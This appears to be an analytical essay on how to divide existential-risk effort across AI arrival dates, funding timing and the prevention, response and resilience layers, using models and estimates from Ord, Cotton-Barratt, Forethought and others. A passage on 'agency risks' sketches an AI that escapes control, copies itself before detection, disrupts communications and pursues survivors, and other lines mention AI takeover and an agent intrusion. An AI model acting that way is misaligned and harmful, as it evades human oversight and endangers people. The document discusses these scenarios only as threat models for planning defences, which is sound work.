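Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters, since people can redirect them when they learn more. He allowed exceptions for early research that would attract other researchers or show whether a risk was credible.

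That advice assumed, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and his own median date is now 2038. By his reasoning, the balance should have shifted toward specific research on AI.

Nearsightedness also varies from one danger to another. People working on AI safety in 2016 had to guess what kind of system they were trying to make safe, because nobody had yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Mirror life may be decades away, but the main protective measure, not making it, is already known, so a treaty banning mirror organisms is unlikely to be the wrong kind of measure.

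The argument for waiting is strongest if most of the danger comes at the end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company over about 18 months, during which its systems progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. Safety research done late in that period may be more productive, and less of it goes out of date before the strongest systems appear. But it comes too late to reduce the risk from the systems the company has already been running. Anyone deciding whether to wait therefore needs to know how much of the total risk would arise during the wait.

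### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to prioritize early scenarios even when they are less likely. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so one more person makes a bigger difference.

The argument depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Suppose that solving a problem takes an unknown amount of effort, somewhere between *a* and *b* units, and that the range covers several powers of ten. If each power of ten is equally likely, the chance that *x* units will be enough is

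ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Every doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the range spans six powers of ten, a doubling adds about 5 percentage points, whether the field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The slope of the formula is 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*a*)), so the value of one more unit of effort is proportional to 1/*x*. An extra researcher therefore adds about a hundred times as much to the chance of success in a field of 10 as in a field of 1,000.

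The relevant *x* is all the effort the problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution, including work that other people will do in the future. Call this total *r*, and let *p* be the chance of ever having to face the problem. An extra unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to *p*/*r*. Cotton-Barratt also multiplies by a factor *n* for how relevant work done today will turn out to be, which is where nearsightedness comes in. The value of work on the early scenario (E), relative to work on the later one (L), is

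*p*(E)/*p*(L) × *n*(E)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(E)

The same formula can compare two different risks. If the possible difficulty of one spans six powers of ten and that of the other spans three, the answer changes by a factor of two at most, so Cotton-Barratt leaves this difference out of the simple version.

Since *r* is uncertain, the calculation should use the average of 1/*r* rather than the average of *r*. For example, if *r* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 units of effort, its average is 505. But the average of 1/*r* is about 0.05, the same as if *r* were certain to be about 20. A real chance that hardly anyone else will work on a problem is therefore a strong reason to work on it.

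### The estimates of 2015

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives "soon", which then meant within 20 years, with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of later arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
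| Total effort the problem will receive, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians of the first three ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but an extra unit of direct work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on later arrival, mainly because the later problem would receive ten times as much effort.

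This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work done today leads other people to do more. If people have done *h* units of work on a problem so far and the total grows exponentially, one extra unit raises the total by a fraction 1/*h*, and the total stays higher by that fraction forever. Because success depends on the logarithm of effort, a 1 percent increase in the total adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in 10 years or 50. The value of an extra unit is then proportional to *p*/*h*. The medians give a ratio of 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

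Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. Together they suggest a division of labor much like Ord's, in which people doing direct research give extra weight to early scenarios and people whose work mainly attracts others give more weight to later ones.

The numbers are not very reliable, since they come from a few people at one institute. In the direct-work model, combining the lowest estimates for each input gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. If only one input changes and the others stay at their medians, the direct-work result reverses only with one researcher's estimate that the later problem would receive just 1.4 times as much effort as the early one.

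Cotton-Barratt warns that the answer could change a lot if returns are not logarithmic. Assuming logarithmic returns suits a problem of completely unknown difficulty. But if researchers knew that making advanced AI safe would take at least ten years of work, extra work to prepare for its arrival in three years would achieve nothing, however neglected that scenario was.

### The same formula with a five-year window

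A 20-year window is too wide for many decisions in 2026, but the direct-work model can be rerun with "early" meaning within five years. The first of its three inputs comes from a forecast, and the other two are assumptions.

Ord's one in five chance of arrival within five years leaves four in five for everything later, a ratio of 0.25. This calculation keeps the 2015 ratio of 1.5 for the relevance of today's work. To compare total effort, it assumes that an early arrival would come after three years and a later one after 15. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by 21 percent a year. Twelve extra years of growth at that rate would multiply total effort by 9.8, which is close to the 2015 median, so the calculation uses a ratio of 10.

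The result is 0.25 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.75 in favor of early scenarios. That is slightly higher than in 2015, even though the window is only a quarter as long.

| Input | Value used | Later scenarios come out ahead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within five years | 20% | below about 6% |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 1.5 | below 0.4 |
| Total effort, later to early | 10 | below 2.7 |

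The relevance ratio is unlikely to reverse the result, because people would have to understand an AI system arriving in 2040 much better than one arriving in 2029.

Someone with a different forecast of early arrival could reach the opposite conclusion. The expert panel's answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of arrival by 2039, so the panel's chance for the next five years must be well below Ord's. If that five-year chance were 5 percent, the result would be 0.8, which slightly favors later scenarios.

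Total effort is the least reliable input, even for someone who accepts Ord's forecast. If the field stopped growing and did the same amount of work every year, late scenarios would get 15 years of effort and early ones three, a ratio of 5, and early scenarios would still be ahead by 1.9 to 1. But if governments and companies rushed in during the last few months in either scenario and did the equivalent of 50 years of work at today's pace, the totals would be 65 and 53, a ratio of 1.2. The result would then drop to 0.46 to 1, putting late scenarios ahead. The case for direct work on early scenarios therefore depends on there being no such rush, or on the rushed work being much less useful than earlier work.

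In the growth model, early scenarios would take priority only if people had already done more than four times as much work on later scenarios as on early ones. The median estimate in 2015 was three times as much, and nobody has published a newer one. So recruiting and field building probably still do more good in later scenarios.

### What success is worth in each scenario

The formulas so far treat preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable no matter when the catastrophe would happen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, also accounts for how good the future would be afterwards. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Leverage is the expected effect of a unit of effort if a particular scenario comes about. For work against AI takeover, it is the reduction in the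 chance of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one.

To estimate that value, two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, multiplied the chances of getting through four further problems:

- fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly all the world's resources
- another catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic
- power going to people whose values would never lead to a good future, even after careful thought
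- societies settling on bad values too early, or failing to strike bargains between different values

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future is likely to be, but both rate 2035 highest. Forethought estimates that the 2035 future is 30 to 50 percent more valuable than the 2027 one and 55 to 90 percent more valuable than the 2045 one. The 90 percent figure seems to include an arithmetic error, because Mia's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which would make her 2035 future about 75 percent better than her 2045 one.

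The 2027 future scores lower mainly because very fast progress would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and the 2045 future mainly because an authoritarian government, especially China's, would be more likely to lead in AI. Someone who judged the politics differently would get different numbers. Forethought is unsure of its estimates and says that making them on another day could easily have put 2027 on top. It considers the idea of including the value of the future more important than the figures.

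On these estimates, a person who could reduce the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately would meet that condition. Such people would be scarce because there would be no time to train others.

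Forethought thinks funders should concentrate on scenarios in which AI research is automated closer to 2035. If it is automated by the end of 2027, there may be few good ways to spend tens of billions of dollars before then, because new organizations need time to hire and learn. With more time, funders can expand gradually. Progress may also be slower in the later scenarios, which would give donors longer to pay for large amounts of safety research by AI systems that people still control.

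Some people are trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as making AI-assisted coups harder. Forethought tentatively recommends that they focus on scenarios more than ten years away, because their work is wasted if AI takes over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if there is more time to prepare.

Leverage doesn't account for how likely each scenario is, so it isn't enough to decide what to work on. Ord's forecast gives about a 20 percent chance of arrival in the next five years and about 30 percent between then and 2038. If those periods stand in for the short and medium scenarios, the medium one is one and a half times as likely as well as 30 to 50 percent more valuable. To prefer the short scenario, a researcher would then have to achieve about twice as much risk reduction in it as in the medium one, which is much more than the 1.3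 times required when likelihood is ignored. Someone with rare skills and good connections inside an AI company could still do that.

### How fast to spend

A donor can save for later more easily than a researcher can, so timing matters even more for money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder with $4 billion who can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or invest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more helps a great deal, and beyond some point extra preparation adds little. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

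| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with little time has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades does better to let the money grow first. Actual spending in 2022 was at most 3 percent of capital, lower than every figure in the table.

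Cook and Corlouer also tested a case in which the funder received a clear warning shortly before AI arrived and could spend a tenth of its money over the last six months. This raised the chance of success by 36 percent in relative terms. It also made it better to spend more in the years before, perhaps because late spending achieves more when it can build on existing research.

Cook and Corlouer's results depend on guesses about investment returns and how quickly extra spending loses its effect. An older model in the forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* never put the best spending rate above 5 percent a year, even with a very early arrival. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that the money available to AI safety would keep growing, at 20 percent a year at first. The company behind the FTX Foundation, one of the two main funders they named, collapsed the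 following month, and the risk of such losses reduces the value of saving for later.

In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson argue for saving most philanthropic money to spend during the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress that might follow once AI automates AI research. They argue that investments could grow 10 to 100 times in value by then, and that donors could hire AI systems instead of struggling to find qualified people.

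The *p*/*r* formula shows a weakness in the argument about investment returns. If the savings of a donor and of every other donor who owns AI shares grow tenfold, total effort also grows tenfold, and the donor contributes the same fraction of it as before. The donor gains only by getting better returns than other donors. The argument about hiring AI systems is stronger, but it requires that people still control those systems and can trust the systems' safety research when both are most in doubt.

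Coefficient Giving takes nearly the opposite view in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The grantmaker expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon, and reasons that organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. It therefore values money received now more than money received in two years. The two positions are partly compatible, since money spent now on building organizations would also make later money more useful.

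### Projects that take years

In an essay on broad timelines published by Forethought this year, Ord discusses when a slow project is still worth starting. A book takes about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first. If the book would be useless after that, its expected value is 80 percent of what it would be if there were no chance of AI arriving first.

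More generally, a project keeps a share of its value equal to the probability that AI has not arrived by the time the project produces its benefits. That probability varies widely across the forecasts in the previous section.

| Forecast | Project that pays off in five years | Project that pays off in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 37 to 50% | Less than 24% |
| Ord | 80% | 50% |
| Panel experts | Over 80% | About 80% |

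On Ord's forecast, a five-year project is the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. On Kokotajlo's, the threshold is two to nearly three times. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so even a large discount may not change the decision. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

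AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate direct work more valuable. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a longer project will finish too late. His figure of 80 percent fits a book better than a program that would train researchers every year for decades. Even if the program had started well, the arrival of AI would cut off its later years, so it would lose more than 20 percent of its value.

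Ord's examples of slow projects include founding a research field, taking a PhD and working up to a senior position in government. He also describes starting Giving What We Can with MacAskill in 2009. It encourages people to donate part of their income and now has more than 10,000 members. He hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AI might arrive too soon, but he is glad he wrote it. These successes show that slow projects can do a great deal of good, but they are a poor guide to the average because most new organizations and books achieve far less.

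Slow projects also face nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing conditions years ahead. By 2035 different companies may lead in AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and public opinion may have turned against AI. Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on details of today's world, and more open to plans that couldn't work yet. A new research field can adapt to such changes more easily than a detailed agreement with today's leading companies.

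### Where money and people go now

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided working on early scenarios, because anyone who spends 20 years preparing for an early arrival they give a 1 percent chance will very probably look foolish afterwards. Ord now thinks that the world as a whole prepares too little for an early arrival, but that people who work on AI risk already hedge strongly against one and may even have bet on it.

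Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking, and gives the possibility of transformative AI within a few years as one of its main reasons. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants grew from $65 million in 2025 to over $150 million by the time it published these figures.

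Other funders have expanded too. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main ones, relying partly on best guesses. Its figures total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the 2026 total, so its view of AI timelines strongly influences the whole field.

Neither source breaks down its figures by when the money is meant to pay off. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates. It says most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer. The type of project is not a reliable sign of which dates a funder has in mind. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research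 organization. Ord lists founding an organization as a slow project, but Coefficient Giving presents the grant as part of its effort to move faster.

The staffing figures are older but more detailed. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar subjects. In 2022 there were about 300 in technical research and 100 in the other group. The table covers several categories of technical work at organizations that were still active, and its totals are sums of the entries in the published list.

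| Type of technical work | Full-time workers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 122 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities and behavior | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed systems in general) | 8 |
| All technical work | 620 |

Roughly half of the technical researchers work in the first three categories, which mostly study the kinds of AI that exist today. Only about 1 percent work on agent foundations, which should stay relevant even if a completely different kind of AI comes along. These figures give some support to Ord's suspicion, but they are clearer evidence that researchers favor one type of technology than that they expect transformative AI by a particular date. If the AI that transforms the world in 2040 descends from today's language models, research on those models will still be useful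 then.

Commenters pointed out that the count omits many academics and others who do relevant work outside AI safety organizations. It also overcounts some broader institutes, including one with 25 listed staff, of whom perhaps a quarter work on AI safety.

Strongly favoring early-arrival scenarios would not necessarily be a mistake. In the five-year version of the direct-work model, early scenarios are the better choice as long as the later problem is expected to receive at least 2.7 times as much total effort. If future researchers will supply more than that, nearly all of today's direct research should go toward preparing for an early arrival. Ord's concern applies better to slow projects, where working harder later cannot make up for a late start.

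No one knows whether specialists neglect such projects. Funders could find out with little effort by recording when they expect each grant to produce results, then adding up how much of their money would still be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2029, 2035 or 2045.

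## Dividing effort between prevention, response and resilience

A funder who knows when a grant should produce results still has to choose which stage of a catastrophe to work on. Money for reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic could go to screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks or building shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort protection into prevention, response and resilience, and offer a simple way to compare the three.

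### A product of three chances

A danger causes human extinction only if it starts a catastrophe, the catastrophe becomes global, and the global catastrophe kills everyone or leaves survivors who never recover. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, *g* the chance that it becomes global once it has started, and *e* the chance that it ends in extinction once it is global. The chance of extinction is then

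*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* is 10 percent, *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 5 percent, then *p* is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

Halving any of the three chances halves the extinction risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which one people can halve the most times with the money available. Percentage points are a poor guide, because cutting *c* by 2 points, from 10 to 8 percent, removes 20 percent of the extinction risk, while cutting *e* by 2 points, from 5 to 3 percent, removes 40 percent. But the second cut may be much harder, because it has to eliminate two fifths of the ways a global catastrophe could kill everyone.

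A chance close to 100 percent is often the hardest to halve. A very large asteroid, for example, would do global damage at once, so money is better spent on deflecting it and securing food than on response.

### Why a large budget should cover all three layers

The usual reason for funding prevention, response and resilience together is diminishing returns. The first money spent on one layer pays for the easiest improvements, after which further money may achieve more in another.

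Suppose spending $*x* billion on prevention divides *c* by 1 + *x*, spending it on response divides *g* by 1 + *x*/2, and spending it on resilience divides *e* by 1 + *x*/4. Halving *c* then costs $1 billion, halving *g* costs $2 billion and halving *e* costs $4 billion. The first $1 billion should all go to prevention. The next $4 billion should be split equally between prevention and response, and resilience should get money only when the budget exceeds $5 billion.

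| How to spend $8 billion | Share of the original risk that remains |
|---|---|
| $4 billion on prevention, $3 billion on response, $1 billion on resilience (the best split) | 6.4% |
| An equal amount on each | 7.0% |
| Everything on prevention | 11.1% |

In this example, funding all three layers matters more than finding the exact split, which helps because nobody knows the real costs. A small budget is better spent on the cheapest layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that defending in depth tends to be best only when people can spend a lot in total. That total includes everyone's spending, so a small donor may do most good by supporting a layer that larger funders have neglected.

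### Counting catastrophes that humanity survives

The model measures only extinction risk, which makes resilience look better than it would if survivable catastrophes also counted. With the figures above, the chance of a global catastrophe that humanity survives is 1.9 percent, 19 times the chance of extinction. Prevention and response reduce both risks, but a shelter that saves the last few thousand people prevents only extinction, after billions have already died.

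How much this matters depends on how much worse extinction is than a global catastrophe. The table uses the same three probabilities and leaves out catastrophes that stay local.

| Badness of extinction relative to a global catastrophe | Expected harm avoided by halving *c* or *g* | Expected harm avoided by halving *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 16% |
| 100 times | 50% | 42% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 49% |

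A government that mainly serves its present citizens should therefore favor prevention and response. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be thousands of times worse has little reason to change the balance. The last column also understates the value of some resilience measures, since food reserves would save lives even in a catastrophe too small to kill everyone.

Some existential catastrophes do not fit the third factor. For a worldwide dictatorship, *e* would have to mean the chance that it becomes permanent, and shelters and food stores would do little to lower that chance.

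### Six measures when warning is short

The formula leaves out time. A measure that would halve a risk is worthless if it arrives too late, and a measure tailored to one danger usually has to wait until someone identifies that danger. The table shows, for two measures from each layer, whether each would arrive in time and whether it has to wait for the danger to be identified.

| Layer | Measure | Does someone have to identify the danger first? | Can it be ready within a year? |
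|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Screening of DNA orders | Yes for sequences, no for customers | In part |
| Prevention | Limits on deploying AI models | Partly, because tests look for particular abilities | Yes, for models that companies host |
| Response | Early detection of pathogens | No, if laboratories sequence everything in a sample | In part |
| Response | Emergency plans for AI incidents | Only in outline | Yes |
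| Resilience | Stockpiled protective equipment | Only that it spreads through the air | Yes, for essential workers |
| Resilience | Food supply that can withstand a disaster | Only that harvests or trade could fail | Plans yes, large reserves no |

DNA screening has taken the longest. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and by the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software that companies could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The US government issued a binding policy on 5 November 2026. The policy came 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

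The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. Privately funded buyers are exempt. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers early in its next term, with regulations to follow within a year. Full coverage would therefore probably come in 2028 at the earliest.

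The US policy on synthetic DNA has gaps too. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, Kevin Esvelt warns that an attacker could order many short fragments from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can modify a pathogen's DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy applies only within the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may start screening anyway to keep their American customers. Even optimists expect wide coverage to take years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) aims for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

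AI deployment limits can take effect within days, as the American withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed, but they don't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can release any new model in stages without knowing what might go wrong. Deciding when to halt the release is harder, because safety tests mostly cover abilities that someone has already thought of.

Early detection is most valuable for dangers that grow step by step, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call cascading risks. If an outbreak doubles every five days, finding it 30 days sooner means it is a sixty-fourth of the size. Laboratories can look for an unknown pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in sewage and checking whether any of it is spreading unusually fast. Existing laboratories could begin this in some cities within a year, though a worldwide network would take longer.

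Emergency plans for AI incidents only need to be written down and rehearsed. They should settle who may disconnect a system, how officials will communicate if they cannot trust their networks, and which experts to call. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise making sure that the disaster cannot disable the plan. For example, a plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

Protective equipment works against many airborne pathogens, and reusable respirators keep for years. At an assumed price of $30 each, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Governments would have to order early, because every country wants the same equipment once a pandemic begins.

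A large food reserve cannot be ready within a year. If the world saved 3 percent of its food production every year, a six-month reserve would take almost 17 years to build. Governments could much more quickly prepare plans to ration food and to feed people the crops that now go to farm animals and biofuel. Those plans would help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, any of which could block sunlight and ruin harvests.

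### Preparing for a danger nobody has identified

When the next danger is unknown, the advantage of general-purpose measures depends on how many possible dangers they cover. If the next danger is equally likely to be any of five, a measure that halves the risk from one of them removes 10 percent of the total risk, while a general measure that cuts the risk from each by 15 percent removes 15 percent.

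If someone identifies the danger, a tailored measure can remove 50 percent of the risk, but only if it is ready in time. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the expected reduction in risk is 10 percent. A general measure that removes 15 percent is better unless the tailored one has more than a 30 percent chance of being ready. Short warning therefore favors general measures, even after people have identified the danger.

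The calculation assumes that the general measure helps against all five dangers, and few real measures do.

| Measure | Engineered virus | Mirror bacteria | Nuclear winter | AI that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing sewage | Helps | Standard methods would miss mirror DNA | No help | Helps only if the AI releases a pathogen |
| Respirators | Help | Protect people but not crops | No help | Help only if the AI releases a pathogen |
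| Food reserves | Help if supply breaks down | Help for a limited time | Help a great deal | Help only if the AI does not target the survivors |

Mirror bacteria are a good test because the two biological measures may not work equally well against them. A respirator traps small particles whatever their chemistry, but sequencing relies on enzymes that fit ordinary DNA, so a sewage program designed to catch any pathogen could miss mirror bacteria completely.

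Places also differ in what they can withstand. *No Place to Hide?* reviewed research on nuclear war, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and events that disable electrical systems. It found no place that is resilient against all of them. Australia did best overall, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation. The factors that helped most often were isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralized systems. Several of these conflict, so preparing for one danger can leave a country more exposed to another.

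*Extinction of the human species* argues more broadly for general preparation. A civilization that deals well with pandemics and wars, even ones that could never cause extinction, will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight when something worse arrives. Gronvall similarly wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether the next pandemic is natural or engineered, though she also thinks DNA screening is necessary.

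General measures are therefore a good first investment, particularly if their benefits in ordinary disasters would cover their cost. The case for them is strongest when they protect against a whole family of dangers, such as airborne diseases or failed harvests. It is much weaker for AI, because the three measures in the table help only if the AI attacks in a particular way or does not pursue survivors.

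### When the layers fail together

The formula is correct if *g* and *e* describe the catastrophes that have already passed the earlier layers. It goes wrong when people estimate each chance from a typical catastrophe, because the catastrophes that get past one layer are often those most able to get past the next.

Suppose that nine in ten catastrophes are accidents, with a 10 percent chance of becoming global and then a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The tenth is caused by an intelligent adversary, and has a 90 percent chance of becoming global and then a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Averaged over all catastrophes, the chance of becoming global (*g*) is 18 percent and the chance of then killing everyone (*e*) is 5.9 percent. If the chance of a catastrophe (*c*) is 10 percent, multiplying by these averages gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 940. Calculating the risk separately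 for accidents and adversaries, then adding the results, gives the true figure of about 1 in 220, and adversaries account for 98 percent of it. Someone who used the averages might spend most of the response and resilience money on accidents, which cause almost none of the extinction risk.

Accidents can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the worst accident in aviation history as an example. After a terrorist attack closed one airport, diverted planes crowded another and blocked its usual taxiing routes, which led two of them to collide on the runway. Similarly, humanity might survive either of two global catastrophes alone but not both in quick succession. Regional wars and bad international relations make all kinds of protection harder, so reducing such wars and improving relations may be the most general measure, though probably not a quick one.

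Measures in one layer can also interfere with those in another. For example, travel restrictions that slow the spread of a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment.

An adversary can seek out the weakest point. If 80 percent of DNA companies screened their orders and each caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones, a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28 percent chance of getting a dangerous order filled. A buyer who knew which companies did not screen would almost always succeed. Monrad and colleagues therefore want published information to leave enough doubt that an attacker can't tell which suppliers to approach.

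Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a danger an "agency risk" when someone or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Such an adversary can anticipate plans for survival. A shelter that protects people well from a virus spreading by chance is much less useful against an enemy who knows where it is. One of their examples is an AI system that unexpectedly becomes very capable and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Such a system might copy itself before anyone noticed, disrupt the communications that a response depends on, and then look for survivors.

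If such an AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of getting past each later layer, the extinction risk would be 8.1 percent. Cutting the first chance by 2 percentage points would remove 20 percent of that risk, while cutting the chance of getting past the last layer, resilience, by 2 points would remove about 2 percent. A 2-point cut would therefore reduce the risk about nine times as much through prevention as through resilience, which looked like the best place for it in the original example.

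Response is more useful against weaker AI systems. Hugging Face's staff analyzed an AI agent's intrusion in July 2026, and a similar incident could give people the evidence they need to restrict more capable models. But response plans that work against today's systems probably would not contain one that is much better than people at planning and hacking. For that danger, most of the money should go to prevention, including research on making the system safe.

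### The case for adapting to AI

The argument for prevention seems to conflict with the argument that society should adapt to AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues describe two approaches. The first is to change what AI systems can do or who can get them, and the second is to reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread. They think work on the most advanced AI has neglected the second. Like Helen Toner, they expect restrictions to become less practical as the cost of matching a given model falls. For example, two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

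Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving away access to a company's systems.

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details.
- Defense makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff and limit who has access to sensitive files.
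- Remedy reduces the damage after a successful attack. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful.

Adaptation therefore includes some prevention. DNA screening, for example, could stop a person from making a pathogen with an AI's help even if restrictions on what the AI knows and who can use it have failed, because screening happens at a later step.

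The case for adaptation is strongest when harms are limited and happen repeatedly, since people can learn from each one. Bernardi and colleagues point to Britain, where pedestrian deaths rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Many people died before that happened, and humanity could not learn in this way from its own extinction. Bernardi and colleagues also want society to adapt before harm occurs, which avoids this problem for dangers that people can foresee.

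The disagreement is therefore mostly about which danger matters most. Someone worried about criminals and terrorists should put a lot of money into adaptation, because they will probably get around restrictions on AI models, while someone worried about an AI that adapts faster than society should expect much less from adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues' examples include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Adaptation is more promising there than against a sudden takeover, because people would have time to notice.

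### Slowing or reordering technologies

People can also prevent a catastrophe by delaying the technology that would cause it. Bostrom calls a version of this idea differential technological development: slowing the technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it. Changing the order in which technologies arrive can reduce risk even if all of them are eventually developed. For example, a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives a year before a virus than a year after. This answers an objection that *Differential technological development* raises, that such efforts are futile because someone will eventually develop anything feasible.

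*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three benefits that people often run together:

- Ordering means that a protective technology arrives before the dangerous one.
- Gradualness means that the dangerous technology arrives in small steps, so people see warning signs and know what they are dealing with.
- Distance from now gives more time for all kinds of preparation, including laws and customs that nobody has planned yet.

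Attempts to put safeguards in place before a risky technology spreads can partly fail, as with machines that print DNA in a laboratory. A commenter on the essay hoped that good screening would come before cheap versions of these machines. The new American policy requires machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not approved, but Gronvall points out that it applies only to new machines and that many older ones are already in use. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the older machines, but the policy does not require them to.

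In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. Gradual progress would help, because people could see the danger in existing systems instead of having to extrapolate, as they do today. If AI suddenly began to improve itself quickly, the leading company could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals before governments could reach an agreement.

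### What a year's delay costs

Delaying a technology prolongs any other risks it would have reduced. McAleese estimates how delaying superintelligence would affect both the risk from AI and other risks, using Ord's figures for the latter. He guesses that a superintelligent system created in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would take about 50 years to remove nearly all of that risk. On these assumptions, a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point.

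| Risk that continues during the delay | Added risk per year |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 0.003% |
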